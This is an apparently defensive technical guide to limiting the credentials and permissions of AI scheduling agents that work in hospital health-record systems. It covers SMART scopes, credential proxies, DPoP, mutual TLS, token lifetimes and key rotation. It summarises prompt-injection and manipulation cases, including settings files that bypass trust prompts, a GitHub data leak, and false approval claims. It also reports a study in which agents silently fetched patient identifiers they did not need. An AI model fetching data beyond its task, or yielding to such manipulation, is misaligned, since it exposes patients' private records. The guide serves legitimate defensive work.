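| Reader | `system/Appointment.rs` | Finding patients on the waiting list |
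| Reader | `system/Patient.r` | Getting the phone number of a patient it has found |
| Writer | `system/Appointment.u` | Moving a patient into an open time |

Some EHRs treat every booking as a new appointment, so with those the writer also needs `c`. It doesn't need `d`, because cancelling an appointment in FHIR changes its status and keeps the record.

The daytime agent needs different scopes. It needs `user/Patient.rs` because schedulers look patients up by name, and it might need `user/Appointment.crus` to find, book and move appointments.

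With the new overnight scopes, a thief who steals the reader's key can see contact details and appointments but can't change anything or open a clinical note. A thief who steals the writer's key can change appointments but can't search for them, so they would first have to learn the appointment IDs.

This works only if the two keys are on different servers, because a single break-in to a server holding both would expose both. The language model's tools could use the reader's key, while a small program without a language model holds the writer's key and accepts only requests to put a particular patient in a particular slot. It would first check that the slot is open and that the patient is on the waiting list. Someone who tricked the agent then couldn't make it cancel Monday's clinics.

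The new scopes still allow more than the job requires. Permission to update an appointment includes permission to cancel it, so a thief with the writer's key and a list of IDs could cancel thousands. The EHR's own permissions may be more precise. Amazon Connect Health's list, for instance, has separate functions for booking and cancelling, so a hospital could withhold the cancelling function from an agent that only fills gaps.

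Scopes also can't easily limit the agent to the 6,000 patients with upcoming appointments or waiting-list entries. Leaving out `s` for patient records prevents a thief from searching the patient list directly, but the thief can still search appointments, collect the patient IDs in them and open those records one by one. The thief could open the records of anyone whose past appointments are still in the system.

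A scope could limit appointments by status, but whether the agent should see a patient's record depends on the patient's appointment, which is a separate record. HL7 regards limits that follow links between records as experimental, even on servers that support them. So the hospital will probably have to set the 6,000-patient limit in the permissions of the agent's account, or through an interface that returns only those patients.

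These scopes also don't remove individual fields. `system/Patient.r` covers the whole patient record, including a Social Security number if the EHR puts one there. According to HL7, a server can redact what it returns based on the underlying permissions, so the hospital should ask its EHR company to do this for the agent's account. The hospital can check the result by opening a test patient's record with the agent's token.

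### What EHR products support

A hospital can use only the limits that its EHR enforces, and US certification guarantees less than a scheduling agent needs. HL7's *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities* lists the scopes that certified systems must support. The list includes permission to read and search 24 types of record, but no permission to write. Systems must support limits by search parameter only for certain categories of conditions and observations. Appointments and slots aren't on the list, so certification covers only one of the four scopes in the table, the one for patient records.

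Support for version 2 scopes depends on the product. Epic has supported them since its August 2024 release. A hospital on an older Epic release gets version 1 scopes even if the vendor built its app for version 2. The scopes in a token also depend partly on the functions the developer selected when registering the app, so the reviewer should examine that selection as well as the scopes the app requests.

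Epic's registration rules also give developers a reason to request more access than they need. A developer can't change an app's record after marking it ready for production, and must register a new one instead. A developer who expects to need another function next year may include it now. The hospital should ask the vendor where the agent uses each requested function, and turn down any that the agent doesn't use yet.

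Oracle Health supports both versions of SMART as well as Backend Services. It doesn't accept wildcards, according to Oracle's *Authorization Framework*, so a vendor couldn't get `system/*.cruds` and would have to name each type of record. One of Oracle's example scopes, `user/Appointment.c`, lets an app create appointments but not change existing ones.

Oracle's limits by search parameter are narrower. *Support for new SMART App Launch v2.0.0 features* describes them for apps that patients use, and only for categories of conditions and observations. These limits are about what certification requires and wouldn't help a scheduling agent.

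Greenway Health documents its scopes in the version 1 format. Some newer FHIR servers go further than the EHRs. Health Samurai's *SMART* states that the company's Aidbox server fully supports version 2, including search parameters. But Aidbox is software for building health applications, so that support is useful mainly to a hospital that keeps a separate copy of its data for agents to use.

A documented limit may not work in practice. In *SMARTv2 Epic Endpoint*, Mandel (2021) tested an early version of Epic's support for the new scopes. He asked for permission to read and search a patient's observations. The server gave him permission to create vital signs, which he hadn't requested, but not to search. He could search for vital signs anyway. Epic made its support for the scopes generally available more than three years after the test, so it has probably fixed these problems.

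A reviewer can repeat the test in an afternoon. The vendor gets a token for the hospital's test system, and the reviewer compares the scopes the server granted with those the hospital approved. The reviewer then sends requests that the token shouldn't allow, such as reading a clinical note or deleting an appointment, and checks that the server refuses every one.

### Why the EHR has to enforce the limits

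Vendors sometimes say instead that the agent has no tool for reading clinical notes. This helps if someone tricks the agent, because the agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, but it doesn't stop someone who steals the token and sends requests straight to the EHR.

The same is true of limits in a tool server. Suppose the server offers the agent only a "find open slots" tool but holds a token with the `system/*.rs` scope. A thief who copies the token from the server's memory can read every type of record that the account allows.

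SMART therefore assigns the job to the server that holds the records, and HL7 requires that server to check that each token's scope covers the request. A developer's post on Oracle's forum, *Scopes are present in sandbox but not in sandbox*, gives an example of this check. The developer's app had asked for permission to read specimen records but received a token without that scope, so Oracle's server refused the app's request for a specimen record.

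Limits inside the agent can also fail without any theft. Ganesan describes attacks on AI coding agents in which settings files in a code repository bypassed the prompts asking whether the user trusted the repository. The safeguard ran in the same program as the agent, so material the agent loaded could turn it off. An EHR's permission checks run on a different machine, and a patient's text message cannot change them.

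### Unnecessary access within the agent's permissions

Scopes limit which records an agent can open, but they don't account for whether its current task requires them. The scheduling agent needs phone numbers to text patients but not to count next week's open slots, and a token that includes `system/Patient.r` lets it fetch them for either task.

Lee and colleagues measured how often agents do this. They created 100 synthetic patient records with fake names, Social Security numbers and other identifiers that they could trace. Each agent had one tool that returned identifiers and two that returned only clinical information and lab results. Of the nine tasks, four required identifiers (for example, confirming a patient's date of birth) and five didn't (for example, checking for drug interactions).

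Lee and colleagues varied the agents' instructions. One version told the agent to gather everything it could, another contained no privacy rule, a third told it to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, and the strictest gave a hospital policy restricting the tool. They also varied the user's request. Sometimes the user asked directly, and sometimes the user claimed there was an emergency, told the agent to ignore the privacy rules or said that someone had already approved every tool call. They ran 374,000 trials with five models.

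Three models regularly fetched identifiers they didn't need. Excluding trials that told the models to gather everything, the rates were 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 18.8% for Qwen3.6-Plus and 10.5% for GPT-OSS-120b. Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched unneeded identifiers. GPT-5.5 did so in about 21% of trials when told to gather everything, in 0.5% when given no rule, and never under either written rule.

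Stronger rules helped, and under the strictest policy the three models fetched unneeded identifiers in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. The remaining problem came mostly from the user's wording. False claims of approval were the most effective. Across the versions without the instruction to gather everything, they led the models to fetch identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with about 1% or less for a direct request. A hospital that tests an agent only with polite, ordinary questions would miss almost all of these failures.

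Checking the agent's answers often wouldn't reveal unnecessary access either. Lee and colleagues call it "silent access" when the agent fetches identifiers but doesn't include them in its answer. Under the strictest policy, this happened in 48% to 93% of cases where the three models fetched identifiers unnecessarily. The data may still end up in the agent's transcripts or with the model provider, where someone else could steal it. The extra access didn't clearly make the answers more complete.

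Lee and colleagues then tested a check that ran before each request for identifiers. It used the user's question, the hospital policy and the agent's reasoning, but not the patient's data, to determine whether the task required identifiers. They applied it to requests that DeepSeek V4 Pro had made under the strictest policy. The rate of silent access was 3.72% without a check, about 0.02% when DeepSeek V4 Pro checked its own requests, and zero when Claude Opus 4.8 checked them.

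A hospital would probably get worse results. The check received the same criterion that Lee and colleagues used to label which tasks required identifiers, so it didn't have to work out the right answer independently. Real requests are often less clear. A fixed rule based on task type also reduced the rate to zero, but it used those labels directly, so it couldn't make a mistake.

The experiment also tested only requests from users, not stolen credentials or instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The check limits what a misled agent fetches, but if it runs in the vendor's software, a thief who has the token can bypass it. Scopes and account permissions still limit what the thief can take.

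SMART offers a simpler way to get some of the same benefit. HL7 advises limiting each access token in Backend Services to the resources requested. The scheduling agent could therefore request a token without access to patient records when it counts open slots, and one with access only when it needs to text someone. Anyone who stole the first token would get no phone numbers. However, a thief with the signing key could still request every scope the hospital has approved.

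### Do narrow permissions stop agents from working?

Vendors often object that an agent with narrow permissions will keep failing at legitimate tasks. If staff can't rely on the agent, they may go back to giving it a clinician's login, which would be worse than giving it slightly broader permissions than it needs.

The figures from Lee and colleagues suggest that precise limits block few legitimate requests. In the four tasks that required identifiers, the check wrongly blocked 1.253% of requests when DeepSeek V4 Pro ran it and 0.574% when Claude Opus 4.8 did. The fixed rule blocked none, again because it used the labels. If the scheduling agent needed 200 phone numbers a night, about one to three requests would be wrongly blocked, and staff could handle those in the morning. This estimate is also optimistic, because Lee and colleagues measured wrongly blocked requests with only two of the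 seven kinds of wording.

A vaguer limit did more harm. Claude Opus 4.8, which never fetched identifiers it didn't need, skipped 15.4% of the lookups that its tasks required when instructed not to access identifiers unless strictly necessary. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the check judged requests that DeepSeek V4 Pro had already made. But they suggest that a hospital should specify which tasks need which data instead of telling the agent to be careful.

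Lee and colleagues recommend letting staff override a blocked request, with a record of who did it and why, because people tend to look for ways around a block they can't lift. For the scheduling agent, the override could pass the task to a person at the appointment desk. The agent shouldn't be able to approve an override, since false claims of approval misled the models most often.

Unlike a mistaken check, a missing scope makes the server refuse that type of request every time, so the vendor should find the problem in testing. Fixing it can still take a while, especially if the developer has to register a new version of the app and each hospital has to approve it.

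Missing permissions are more dangerous when a search appears to succeed. HL7 notes that a server may accept a search but leave out records the client isn't allowed to see. If the scheduling agent can't see appointments at a psychiatric clinic, it might tell a patient that they have no appointment on Tuesday when they do. The vendor should test this with invented patients whose appointments the agent can't see. In those cases, the agent should refer the patient to the appointment desk rather than say that no appointment exists.

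## Storing credentials out of the agent's reach and binding tokens to a key

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but they don't make it harder to steal. How easily a thief can steal and use a credential depends on where the vendor stores it and whether a copy works from another computer.

### Four ways to store a secret

The options below run from weakest to strongest.

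| Where the secret is | Who can copy it | What an intruder inside the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable or file | The agent, every package inside it, other software under the same account, and anyone who can read the backups | Copy the secret and use it anywhere |
| Secrets vault | The vault's administrators, and any program that can pass as the agent | Fetch the secret and use it anywhere |
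| Credential proxy | The proxy and the people who administer it | Send requests through the proxy |
| Secure hardware | Nobody, if the hardware works as intended | Get signatures for as long as the intrusion lasts |

A vault encrypts secrets, records each time a program fetches one, and gives the vendor a single place to replace them. Someone who copies the agent's code doesn't get the keys stored in the vault. But malicious code inside the agent can read a key from memory once the agent has fetched it, and may also be able to open the vault, as the Shai-Hulud worm was built to do.

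A credential proxy adds the secret after the request has left the agent, so the agent never has it. But as Ganesan points out, secrets behind a vault or proxy are still bearer credentials, so a thief who gets into the proxy can copy them and use them anywhere.

Secure hardware is a chip, or a cloud service built on one, that creates a private key and signs with it but never releases it. This protection works only for keys used for signing. The scheduling agent's text-messaging company expects to receive the API key itself, so some program has to hold that key in readable form, and a proxy is the best place for it.

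The vendor can move the agent's SMART signing key into hardware without changing the EHR, because the authorization server receives only the signature. In the earlier estimate, a thief who copied this key could read all 400,000 records. If the key can't be copied, the thief must either steal an access token, which exposes 3,000 records before it expires, or stay inside the vendor's systems and keep requesting signatures. The reviewer should ask whether the hardware generated the key. If the vendor created it on a laptop and imported it later, there may be other copies.

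### An audit of nine agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes how a health technology company stored the credentials of nine AI agents. The company's subsidiaries serve large hospital networks with products such as clinical AI and note-taking software, but the nine agents seem to have done software development and office work. Maiti mentions credentials for GitHub, Slack and a language model, but none for an EHR, so the audit is evidence about how a health vendor handles credentials, not about clinical agents.

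Each agent ran on its own virtual machine using OpenClaw, the software in the *Agents of Chaos* experiments. On March 11, 2026, an automated audit searched all nine machines for exposed secrets and found four serious problems:

- On one machine, `.bashrc`, a file of commands that runs when a user opens a command line, set 12 credentials as environment variables. They included a GitHub access token and credentials for Amazon's language-model service.
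- On another machine, the same kind of file contained a key for that Amazon service.
- In two cases, every account on the machine could read the configuration file in which OpenClaw stores an agent's credentials.

The company fixed all four the same day. Four less severe findings remained open, involving settings files in various working folders of the agents on two machines. Six of the nine machines had nothing worse than a low-severity finding.

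These results are less reassuring than they look. The audit removed the credentials from the `.bashrc` files but saved backups, which may still contain them. Maiti doesn't report that the company replaced the exposed keys, so any copy made before March 11 may have kept working. The standard for "clean" was also modest, since the company's newest machine setup still stored credentials in plain files. Only the account that owned the files could read them, but that restriction doesn't keep out a malicious package inside the agent.

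The auditor was an AI agent with remote login to all nine machines. Maiti acknowledges that this made it the most valuable target in the fleet, and suggests ordinary scanning software as one alternative. File permissions are easy to check without a language model, so a vendor could use a script that reads the settings and can't change anything.

### How a credential proxy works

Maiti designed a proxy to keep credentials away from agents. It runs beside each agent in a separate container. The agent sends its request without a key, and the proxy adds the key, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the answer. The proxy also limits where requests can go, how many the agent can send and how large they can be.

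Maiti's example is a language model's API key, which the proxy only has to insert. An EHR needs a few more steps. For the overnight scheduling agent, they might look like this:

1. The agent asks the proxy for next week's open slots.
2. The proxy checks that the agent may make this kind of request and hasn't exceeded its limit.
3. If the proxy has no valid access token, it signs an assertion and gets one from the hospital's authorization server.
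4. The proxy attaches the token, sends the request to the EHR and passes back the slots.

If the agent can send its own requests to the authorization server through the proxy, the response will give it an access token, which the proxy was meant to keep from it. The proxy should therefore get tokens itself and never pass them to the agent. It should also attach each credential only to requests for one service. Otherwise an attacker could trick the agent into requesting a page from the attacker's server, and the proxy would send the hospital's token there.

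The proxy also has to be out of the agent's reach, so the two can't share an account. In Maiti's design, the agent's container runs in a sandbox that intercepts its calls to the operating system, so a command the agent runs can't open files in another container. The proxy gets its credentials from the secret store of Kubernetes, the software that manages the containers. Anyone with enough administrative access to Kubernetes can still read them.

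Maiti claims that the proxy "eliminates the entire class" of credential exposure found in the audit, but doesn't measure whether it prevented thefts or leaks. The paper's figures show how much the sandbox slows the agents down. In the abstract, Maiti describes the architecture as deployed in production, but the later account of the machines lists credential exposure among the gaps that remained and refers to the architecture as the "current migration target".

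The dates don't fit either. Maiti reports 90 days of gradual improvement, starting with a machine image from February 3, 2026. The paper is from March 2026, at most 56 days later. The company may have run agents before February, but Maiti describes the February image as the starting point.

The argument for a proxy is still strong, because an agent can't leak a credential it has never had. The malicious Nx packages searched each machine's files for keys, and they would have found none in an agent's container if a proxy held the keys. But the proxy's own packages could be compromised in the same way, so the proxy should contain as little code as possible.

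### How a key-bound token works

A proxy makes tokens harder to copy, but a thief who does copy one can use it unless it is bound to a key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines one way to bind a token to a key. If the hospital's EHR supported DPoP, the scheduling agent would use it as follows.

1. **Key pair.** The agent's software generates a private key and a matching public key. This pair is separate from the SMART signing key.
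2. **Token request.** The software asks the authorization server for an access token in the usual way. It attaches a proof, which is a short signed statement that includes the public key.
3. **Fingerprint.** The server checks the proof and puts a fingerprint of the public key, in the form of a hash, into the access token.
4. **FHIR request.** The software signs a new proof for every request. The proof includes the type of request, the web address, the time, a hash of the access token and an identifier that no other proof uses. The software sends the proof and the token together.
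5. **Checks.** The FHIR server uses the public key in the proof to check the signature, and compares that key's fingerprint with the one in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and matches this token, address and type of request. If any check fails, it must refuse the request.

A thief who copies only the token can't sign a proof with the key the token is bound to. If the thief signs with a different key, the signature will be valid, but that key's fingerprint won't match the one bound to the token. DPoP would therefore cut the number of records exposed by a stolen one-hour token from the 36,000 estimated earlier to zero.

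A thief might also copy a proof, for example from a log that records whole requests. The proof works at only one address and for only a short time, preferably seconds or minutes, but it doesn't cover the search terms that follow the address. In a FHIR search, those terms often specify the patient, so a thief who also had the token could perhaps reuse a proof from one appointment search to look up someone else's appointments. The server can prevent this by rejecting any proof whose identifier it has already seen. Fett and colleagues warn that this isn't always practical when several servers answer at one address and don't share records.

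An intruder who controls the agent's software can also sign proofs dated in the future and take them away to use later. To prevent this, the server can issue an unpredictable value that each new proof must include. SMART's signed assertions don't contain such a value, so an intruder might be able to prepare those in advance too. After a break-in, the vendor should therefore replace the signing key even if it never left the hardware.

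DPoP doesn't help if someone steals the SMART signing key. The thief can generate a new DPoP key pair and use the stolen signing key to request a token bound to that pair. A vendor that can't both protect the signing key and adopt DPoP should usually protect the signing key first.

A hospital's authorization server could issue key-bound tokens while its FHIR server accepts copies of them. Fett and colleagues expect a server that doesn't support DPoP to accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token, ignoring the fingerprint. The reviewer can test for this by sending the FHIR server a valid token for the test system without a proof. The server should refuse it.

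### Mutual TLS

TLS encrypts ordinary web connections. Normally only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too and proves that it has the matching private key.

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how to bind tokens using mutual TLS. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the client's certificate into the access token. When the agent connects to the FHIR server, the server refuses the request unless the agent's certificate matches that fingerprint. The agent doesn't sign a separate proof for each request, so there is no proof to copy from a log.

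Mutual TLS suits the overnight agent, which connects from the vendor's server. It is less suitable for a browser app, because browsers tend to interrupt the user with a prompt to choose a certificate.

Many organizations end the encrypted connection at a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming requests among servers. The FHIR server behind it then doesn't receive the client's certificate, so the load balancer has to pass on the certificate's details in a way that nobody can forge. Campbell and colleagues leave that method to each organization, so the hospital should ask how its EHR host passes them on. Replacing the certificate invalidates the tokens bound to it, but that hardly matters if the agent gets a new token every few minutes.

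### Device-bound browser cookies

Neither method protects the session cookie of an agent that works through a browser. Google developed Device Bound Session Credentials to do this, and Rubery describes them in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*. After a user logs in, Chrome creates a key pair at the website's request and keeps the private key in the computer's security chip. The site stores the public key and issues a short-lived cookie. When the cookie is about to expire, the site issues a new one only if Chrome proves that it still has the private key.

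The copied cookie still works until it expires, because the site checks the key only at renewal. DPoP and mutual TLS are stricter:

| Method | When the server checks for the key | What a thief with only a copy can do |
|---|---|---|
| DPoP | At every request | Nothing |
| Mutual TLS | At every new connection | Nothing |
| Device-bound cookie | When the cookie is due for renewal | Use the cookie until it expires |

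Chrome added Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) on Windows in early 2026. In May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that DBSC was on by default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows. Google reports a significant fall in session theft where DBSC is in use, but gives no figure. A hospital that uses Google's email would get some protection for its staff's mailboxes, where thieves look for other credentials.

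Each website has to add its own support for device-bound sessions, so an EHR company that offers browser access would have to build it before the EHR is protected. Single sign-on is another gap. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, April 2026) described work on keeping a site's session tied to the key that the login system uses. Until both the login system and the EHR support that link, a hospital could have a device-bound login that opens an EHR session with an ordinary cookie.

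The agent's browser may not support the feature either. Helme reports in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that the feature is on by default only on Windows, and that Google is introducing it gradually on Macs. A browser without support uses an ordinary cookie and shows no warning. Helme's Mac was in a comparison group with part of the feature switched off, and nothing on the screen or in Chrome's network log revealed this. A vendor that runs its agents' browsers on Linux servers should therefore assume that the cookies work on any machine, unless it can show that a copy fails on a second one.

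### What SMART, MCP and EHR products support

SMART doesn't require key-bound tokens. HL7's *SMART App Launch* 2.2.0, the current version, lists the features a server can advertise, and neither DPoP nor mutual TLS is among them. Servers may advertise extra features, so an EHR company could add DPoP and still follow the SMART rules.

HL7 also has a guide for registering apps with many health organizations at once, *Security for Scalable Registration, Authentication, and Authorization*. It forbids client secrets and uses certificates to identify clients. The client puts its certificate in a signed statement rather than using mutual TLS, and this doesn't bind the resulting token to a key. Neither DPoP nor mutual TLS appears in the lists of changes for version 2 and the draft of version 3.

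Argonaut Project's *SMART Permission Tickets* (2026), a newer draft, describes a ticket that a trusted organization signs and an app can exchange for access at many hospitals. The ticket can include the fingerprint of the app's key, so that a thief can't exchange a copy without the key. This binding is mandatory when patients get their own data and usually optional between organizations. It covers only the ticket, so the hospital would still have to decide whether to bind the access token it issues in return. The draft also leaves each hospital or network to decide whether AI agents may use tickets.

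MCP is similar to SMART in this respect. Ganesan describes its authorization as issuing bearer tokens by default, with DPoP available as an extension.

The limited evidence on EHR products suggests that they use bearer tokens. MediRecords, a smaller records company, says in its documentation that it supports only bearer tokens. A user's post on Oracle's developer forum, *Scope values to get patient id from token URL*, includes responses from Oracle Health's authorization server that also label the tokens as bearer. The post is undated and concerns an older version of SMART, so Oracle's current practice may differ.

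A hospital can check its own system, whether it comes from Epic, Oracle or another company. Every SMART server has to publish a settings document at its FHIR address followed by `/.well-known/smart-configuration`. Oracle describes how to retrieve its version. The reviewer should look there, and in any separate OAuth settings document, for these two fields:

- `dpop_signing_alg_values_supported` shows that the server can issue DPoP tokens.
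- `tls_client_certificate_bound_access_tokens`, when true, shows that it can bind tokens to certificates.

The token type in the reply that contains a new token is also worth checking. A DPoP token has the type "DPoP". A token with the type "Bearer" doesn't use DPoP, but it may still be bound to a certificate through mutual TLS.

Finance has stricter rules. According to the personal blog youngju.dev (2026), FAPI 2.0, a version of OAuth for banks and other services that handle sensitive data, requires every access token to use DPoP or mutual TLS and forbids client secrets. Health record systems could also require DPoP or mutual TLS, since neither depends on the kind of data the server holds.

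Until then, the hospital may be able to get part of the benefit by accepting the overnight agent's requests only from the vendor's network addresses. Someone elsewhere who stole a copy of the token would have to send requests through the vendor's systems. This is weaker than binding the token to a key, because anyone who breaks into a machine at one of those addresses can use the token from there, and because cloud addresses change over time.

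### The Agent Authenticator proposal

DPoP proves that a caller has a particular key, but not how well that key is protected or whether a person ever agreed to what the agent is doing. In November 2026, Ganesan proposed a design called the Agent Authenticator, intended to cover both. It borrows from passkeys, which let people log in to websites using a key held in their phone or computer. A passkey needs a person to approve each login, so an agent working alone can't use one.

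In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The agent can ask it to sign a request but can't read the keys. If the scheduling agent used it, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The authenticator creates a key for the hospital's EHR and sends evidence of the kind of hardware that protects it.
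2. A named person at the hospital signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists what the agent may do, which actions need fresh approval and when the permission ends.
3. When the agent wants to move an appointment, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request.
4. If the mandate requires approval for the action, the authenticator first sends a description of it to the person's phone. Their approval covers that action only.
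5. The EHR checks the signature, the mandate and any approval, and then issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

The software that runs the agent uses the actual network connection to determine which service each signature is for, and the language model cannot influence this. If someone tricks the agent into contacting a fake copy of the EHR, the authenticator has no key for that address, so the attacker gets no usable signature.

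The evidence about hardware would let the EHR set different rules for different agents. Ganesan defines four levels, from keys in ordinary software up to keys in a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code. A hospital could accept the lowest level for reading open slots and require a higher one for changing appointments. Each request also includes a number that must be higher than the last one. If it isn't, the EHR cancels the key because someone may have cloned it.

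Ganesan hasn't built a full version of this design, measured its speed or usability, or formally verified the protocol. In Ganesan's own judgment, the design would have blocked or contained five known incidents, including the Nx thefts and the GitHub prompt injection. The examples come from coding agents, not health care.

Some of the difficulties look hard to remove. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so the authenticator relies on a software check that someone with administrator access can defeat. EHR companies would also have to accept the new mandates and signatures. For services that don't accept them, Ganesan suggests that the authenticator obtain an ordinary token and keep it away from the model. With today's EHRs, the design might therefore be a credential proxy with better approvals.

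### When an attacker controls the agent

All of these methods prevent copying, but none distinguishes legitimate requests from those an attacker caused the agent to make. An attacker who takes over the scheduling agent's software can send requests through its proxy, which will add a valid token, and can have the agent sign DPoP proofs. Fett and colleagues state that DPoP's security no longer holds once an attacker can run code inside the client, even if the private key can't leave the hardware. Prompt injection has the same effect on a smaller scale.

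An attacker in this position still has to work through the agent, and probably loses access when the vendor shuts it down, unless they have prepared signatures to use later. Their requests also pass through a point the vendor controls, where the vendor can set limits that the agent can't change.

A limit on the number of records is probably the most useful. An attacker who controlled the agent for an eight-hour night could read 288,000 records at ten per second. If the agent normally needs about 200 phone numbers a night, the vendor could set the proxy to stop at 500 patients, which would cut the loss by more than 99%. The proxy has to count the patients in the EHR's responses, not the number of requests, and it needs a separate, lower limit on changes to records.

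A list of permitted destinations makes it harder to send stolen data out. Maiti gives each type of agent its own list and has the network block and record connections to any other destination. But a list of web addresses can be too coarse. Maiti's development agents are allowed to contact GitHub's API, which uses the same address for private and public repositories. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, the agent leaked private information by publishing it on GitHub, so this list wouldn't have stopped it. Maiti's operations agents are allowed to contact Telegram, where an attacker can also have an account.

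The scheduling agent's list has to include its text-messaging company, so the agent also needs the earlier rule that it may text only the number in the patient's record. The proxy should enforce that rule by looking up the number in the EHR, because an attacker who controls the agent could supply a false one.

Some actions need a person's approval, but staff who get too many requests will approve them without reading. Ganesan limits approval requests to actions listed in the mandate and shows exactly what the person is approving, though nobody has tested whether people would read it. The scheduling agent, for example, could move one patient into an open slot automatically, but would need the appointment desk's approval to cancel more than a few appointments. Overnight, those cancellations would queue until morning. The proxy or the EHR, not the agent, has to enforce the wait.

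## Setting expiry, rotating keys and revoking access

A stolen credential works until it expires or someone cancels it. That period is T in the earlier estimate of how many records a thief could read. The hospital and vendor determine much of T in advance, when they choose how long tokens last and how servers store public keys. The rest depends on how quickly a cancellation takes effect.

### How long tokens last

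HL7's current SMART rules, version 2.2, recommend that access tokens for the scheduling agent's daytime app last no more than an hour. For its overnight service, they recommend five minutes and no longer. The five-minute limit on signed assertions is mandatory.

The limits on access tokens are only recommendations, so an EHR can exceed them and still follow SMART. In Epic's example for backend services, the access token lasts an hour, which would give a thief twelve times as long to read records as a five-minute token. In its examples for apps with a user present, the token lasts 54 minutes. The reviewer can check the token's actual lifetime, in seconds, in the `expires_in` field.

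Oracle Health is stricter with apps that act for a user, giving them access tokens that last 570 seconds (9.5 minutes).

Shortening the lifetime of access tokens doesn't affect tokens already issued. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, announced that it would cut the default token lifetime from ten hours to one for Blue Button, a service that lets people on Medicare share their claims data with apps. Tokens issued before the change kept their ten hours. A hospital that shortens token lifetimes after a theft should expect the same, so it also has to revoke the stolen token.

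SMART sets no maximum lifetime for refresh tokens, and the server decides how long they last. At hospitals that use Epic, staff can set the duration when they add the app.

### Idle and absolute limits

An idle limit ends a session after a set period without activity, while an absolute limit ends it a fixed time after login, even if it is still active. The US certification rules that Epic quotes to developers require health software to have an idle limit and to make the user log in again afterward. This protects a screen that a nurse has walked away from.

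An idle limit does little about an agent, which may never be inactive. If the limit is 15 minutes and a browser agent checks for cancelled appointments every minute, the session could stay open for weeks. It would also stay open for a thief who had copied the session cookie. An absolute limit of 12 hours would shut out both, but someone would then have to log the agent in again. This is another reason to run overnight work through SMART Backend Services instead of a browser.

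Refresh tokens can have the same weakness. Oracle ends an app's offline access after more than three months without use. This cuts off apps that have stopped running, but not an agent that runs every night.

Epic offers two ways for an app to renew its access. With rolling refresh, every new refresh token expires at the same time as the first one, so renewing can't extend access past that time. With indefinite access, each new token expires later than the last, so the app can keep renewing forever. Rolling refresh with a limit of about one shift would suit the daytime scheduling agent.

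The hospital should also find out whether the agent's requests count as activity by the scheduler. If they do, the agent could keep the scheduler's session open after the scheduler has gone home, and the online refresh token would keep working.

### How refresh token rotation reveals a theft

With refresh token rotation, the server issues a new refresh token at every renewal and cancels the old one. If someone later presents the old token, two parties may have copies of it. RFC 9700, the Internet Engineering Task Force's current guidance on OAuth security, requires public apps to use either rotation or refresh tokens bound to a key.

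The daytime scheduling agent is a confidential app, so a thief needs its signing key as well as the refresh token. Suppose the thief has both, and access tokens last an hour:

1. At 10:00, the app renews its access and receives refresh token B.
2. At 10:05, the thief copies B and uses it immediately. The server gives the thief refresh token C and an access token that lasts until 11:05.
3. At 11:00, the app presents B. The server has already replaced B, so it refuses the request and cancels C.
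4. The scheduler has to open the app again. The thief's access token works for another five minutes.

The server can't tell which party is the thief, so RFC 9700 has it cancel the newest refresh token, whoever holds it. In this example the thief still had an hour of access. If the scheduler had closed the app at 10:30, the app would never have presented B, and the thief could have kept renewing until the series reached its absolute limit.

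Rotation also causes false alarms. If the connection drops just after the server issues a new refresh token, the app never receives it and tries again with the old one. The server treats this reuse as a sign of theft. An agent that runs several tasks in parallel can cause the same problem. If the access token expires and two workers present the same refresh token at the same time, the first succeeds, and the second sets off the alarm and logs them both out.

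The vendor can avoid the second problem by having one program, such as a credential proxy, renew tokens for all the workers. Some authorization servers also accept the old token for a few seconds after replacing it, which solves most problems with retries but also lets a thief use the old token during that time.

SMART allows servers to rotate refresh tokens but doesn't require it. If the server sends a new refresh token, the app should discard the old one. Oracle's server doesn't send one, so the app keeps using the original, and a thief can use a copy without triggering this kind of alarm. Health Gorilla's *Token Lifecycle* shows a new refresh token in its renewal example, but Health Gorilla runs a health data exchange network, not an EHR.

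The reviewer can test the hospital's own server by using one refresh token twice. The server should refuse the second attempt, and the new refresh token it issued on the first should then stop working too.

### Replacing a signing key

The overnight agent's long-lived secret is its signing key. Each hospital's authorization server keeps a temporary copy, or cache, of the web page where the vendor publishes the matching public key. The vendor can set a limit on how long servers keep the copy, and HL7 forbids them to exceed it.

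With a 24-hour cache, a routine replacement might go like this:

1. **Publish, Monday at 9:00.** The vendor creates a new key pair, preferably in secure hardware. It adds the new public key to the page and leaves the old one there. Each key has its own ID.
2. **Wait until Tuesday at 9:00.** A server that fetched the page just before the change may not look again for almost 24 hours.
3. **Switch.** The agent starts signing with the new key. The vendor checks that every hospital's server accepts it.
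4. **Remove.** When nothing signs with the old key any more, the vendor takes the old public key off the page and destroys the old private key. Some servers may accept the old key for another 24 hours.

If the vendor skips the wait, a server with only the old list won't find the new key and will refuse to issue tokens. In *SMART Launch Auth issues*, on Oracle's developer forum, Singh (2025) describes a similar failure in the other direction, where Singh's app couldn't verify a token because the key that signed it wasn't on Oracle's published list at the time.

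Epic's servers fetch the page again if the stored keys don't verify an assertion, but it is still safer to wait because a vendor may also have customers on other EHRs. According to the integration company Medblocks, athenahealth, another EHR company, recommends the same order of publishing, switching and removing. It advises keeping one to five public keys on the page.

Some vendors give the hospital their public key as a file instead. They then have to send a new file whenever the key changes, although HL7 notes that including the next key in advance helps. Epic tells developers to remove any uploaded keys before they start replacing keys through a web page. Otherwise, the hospital's server might still accept a key the vendor thinks it has retired. Since its February 2024 release, Epic has let hospitals require backend apps to provide their keys through a web page.

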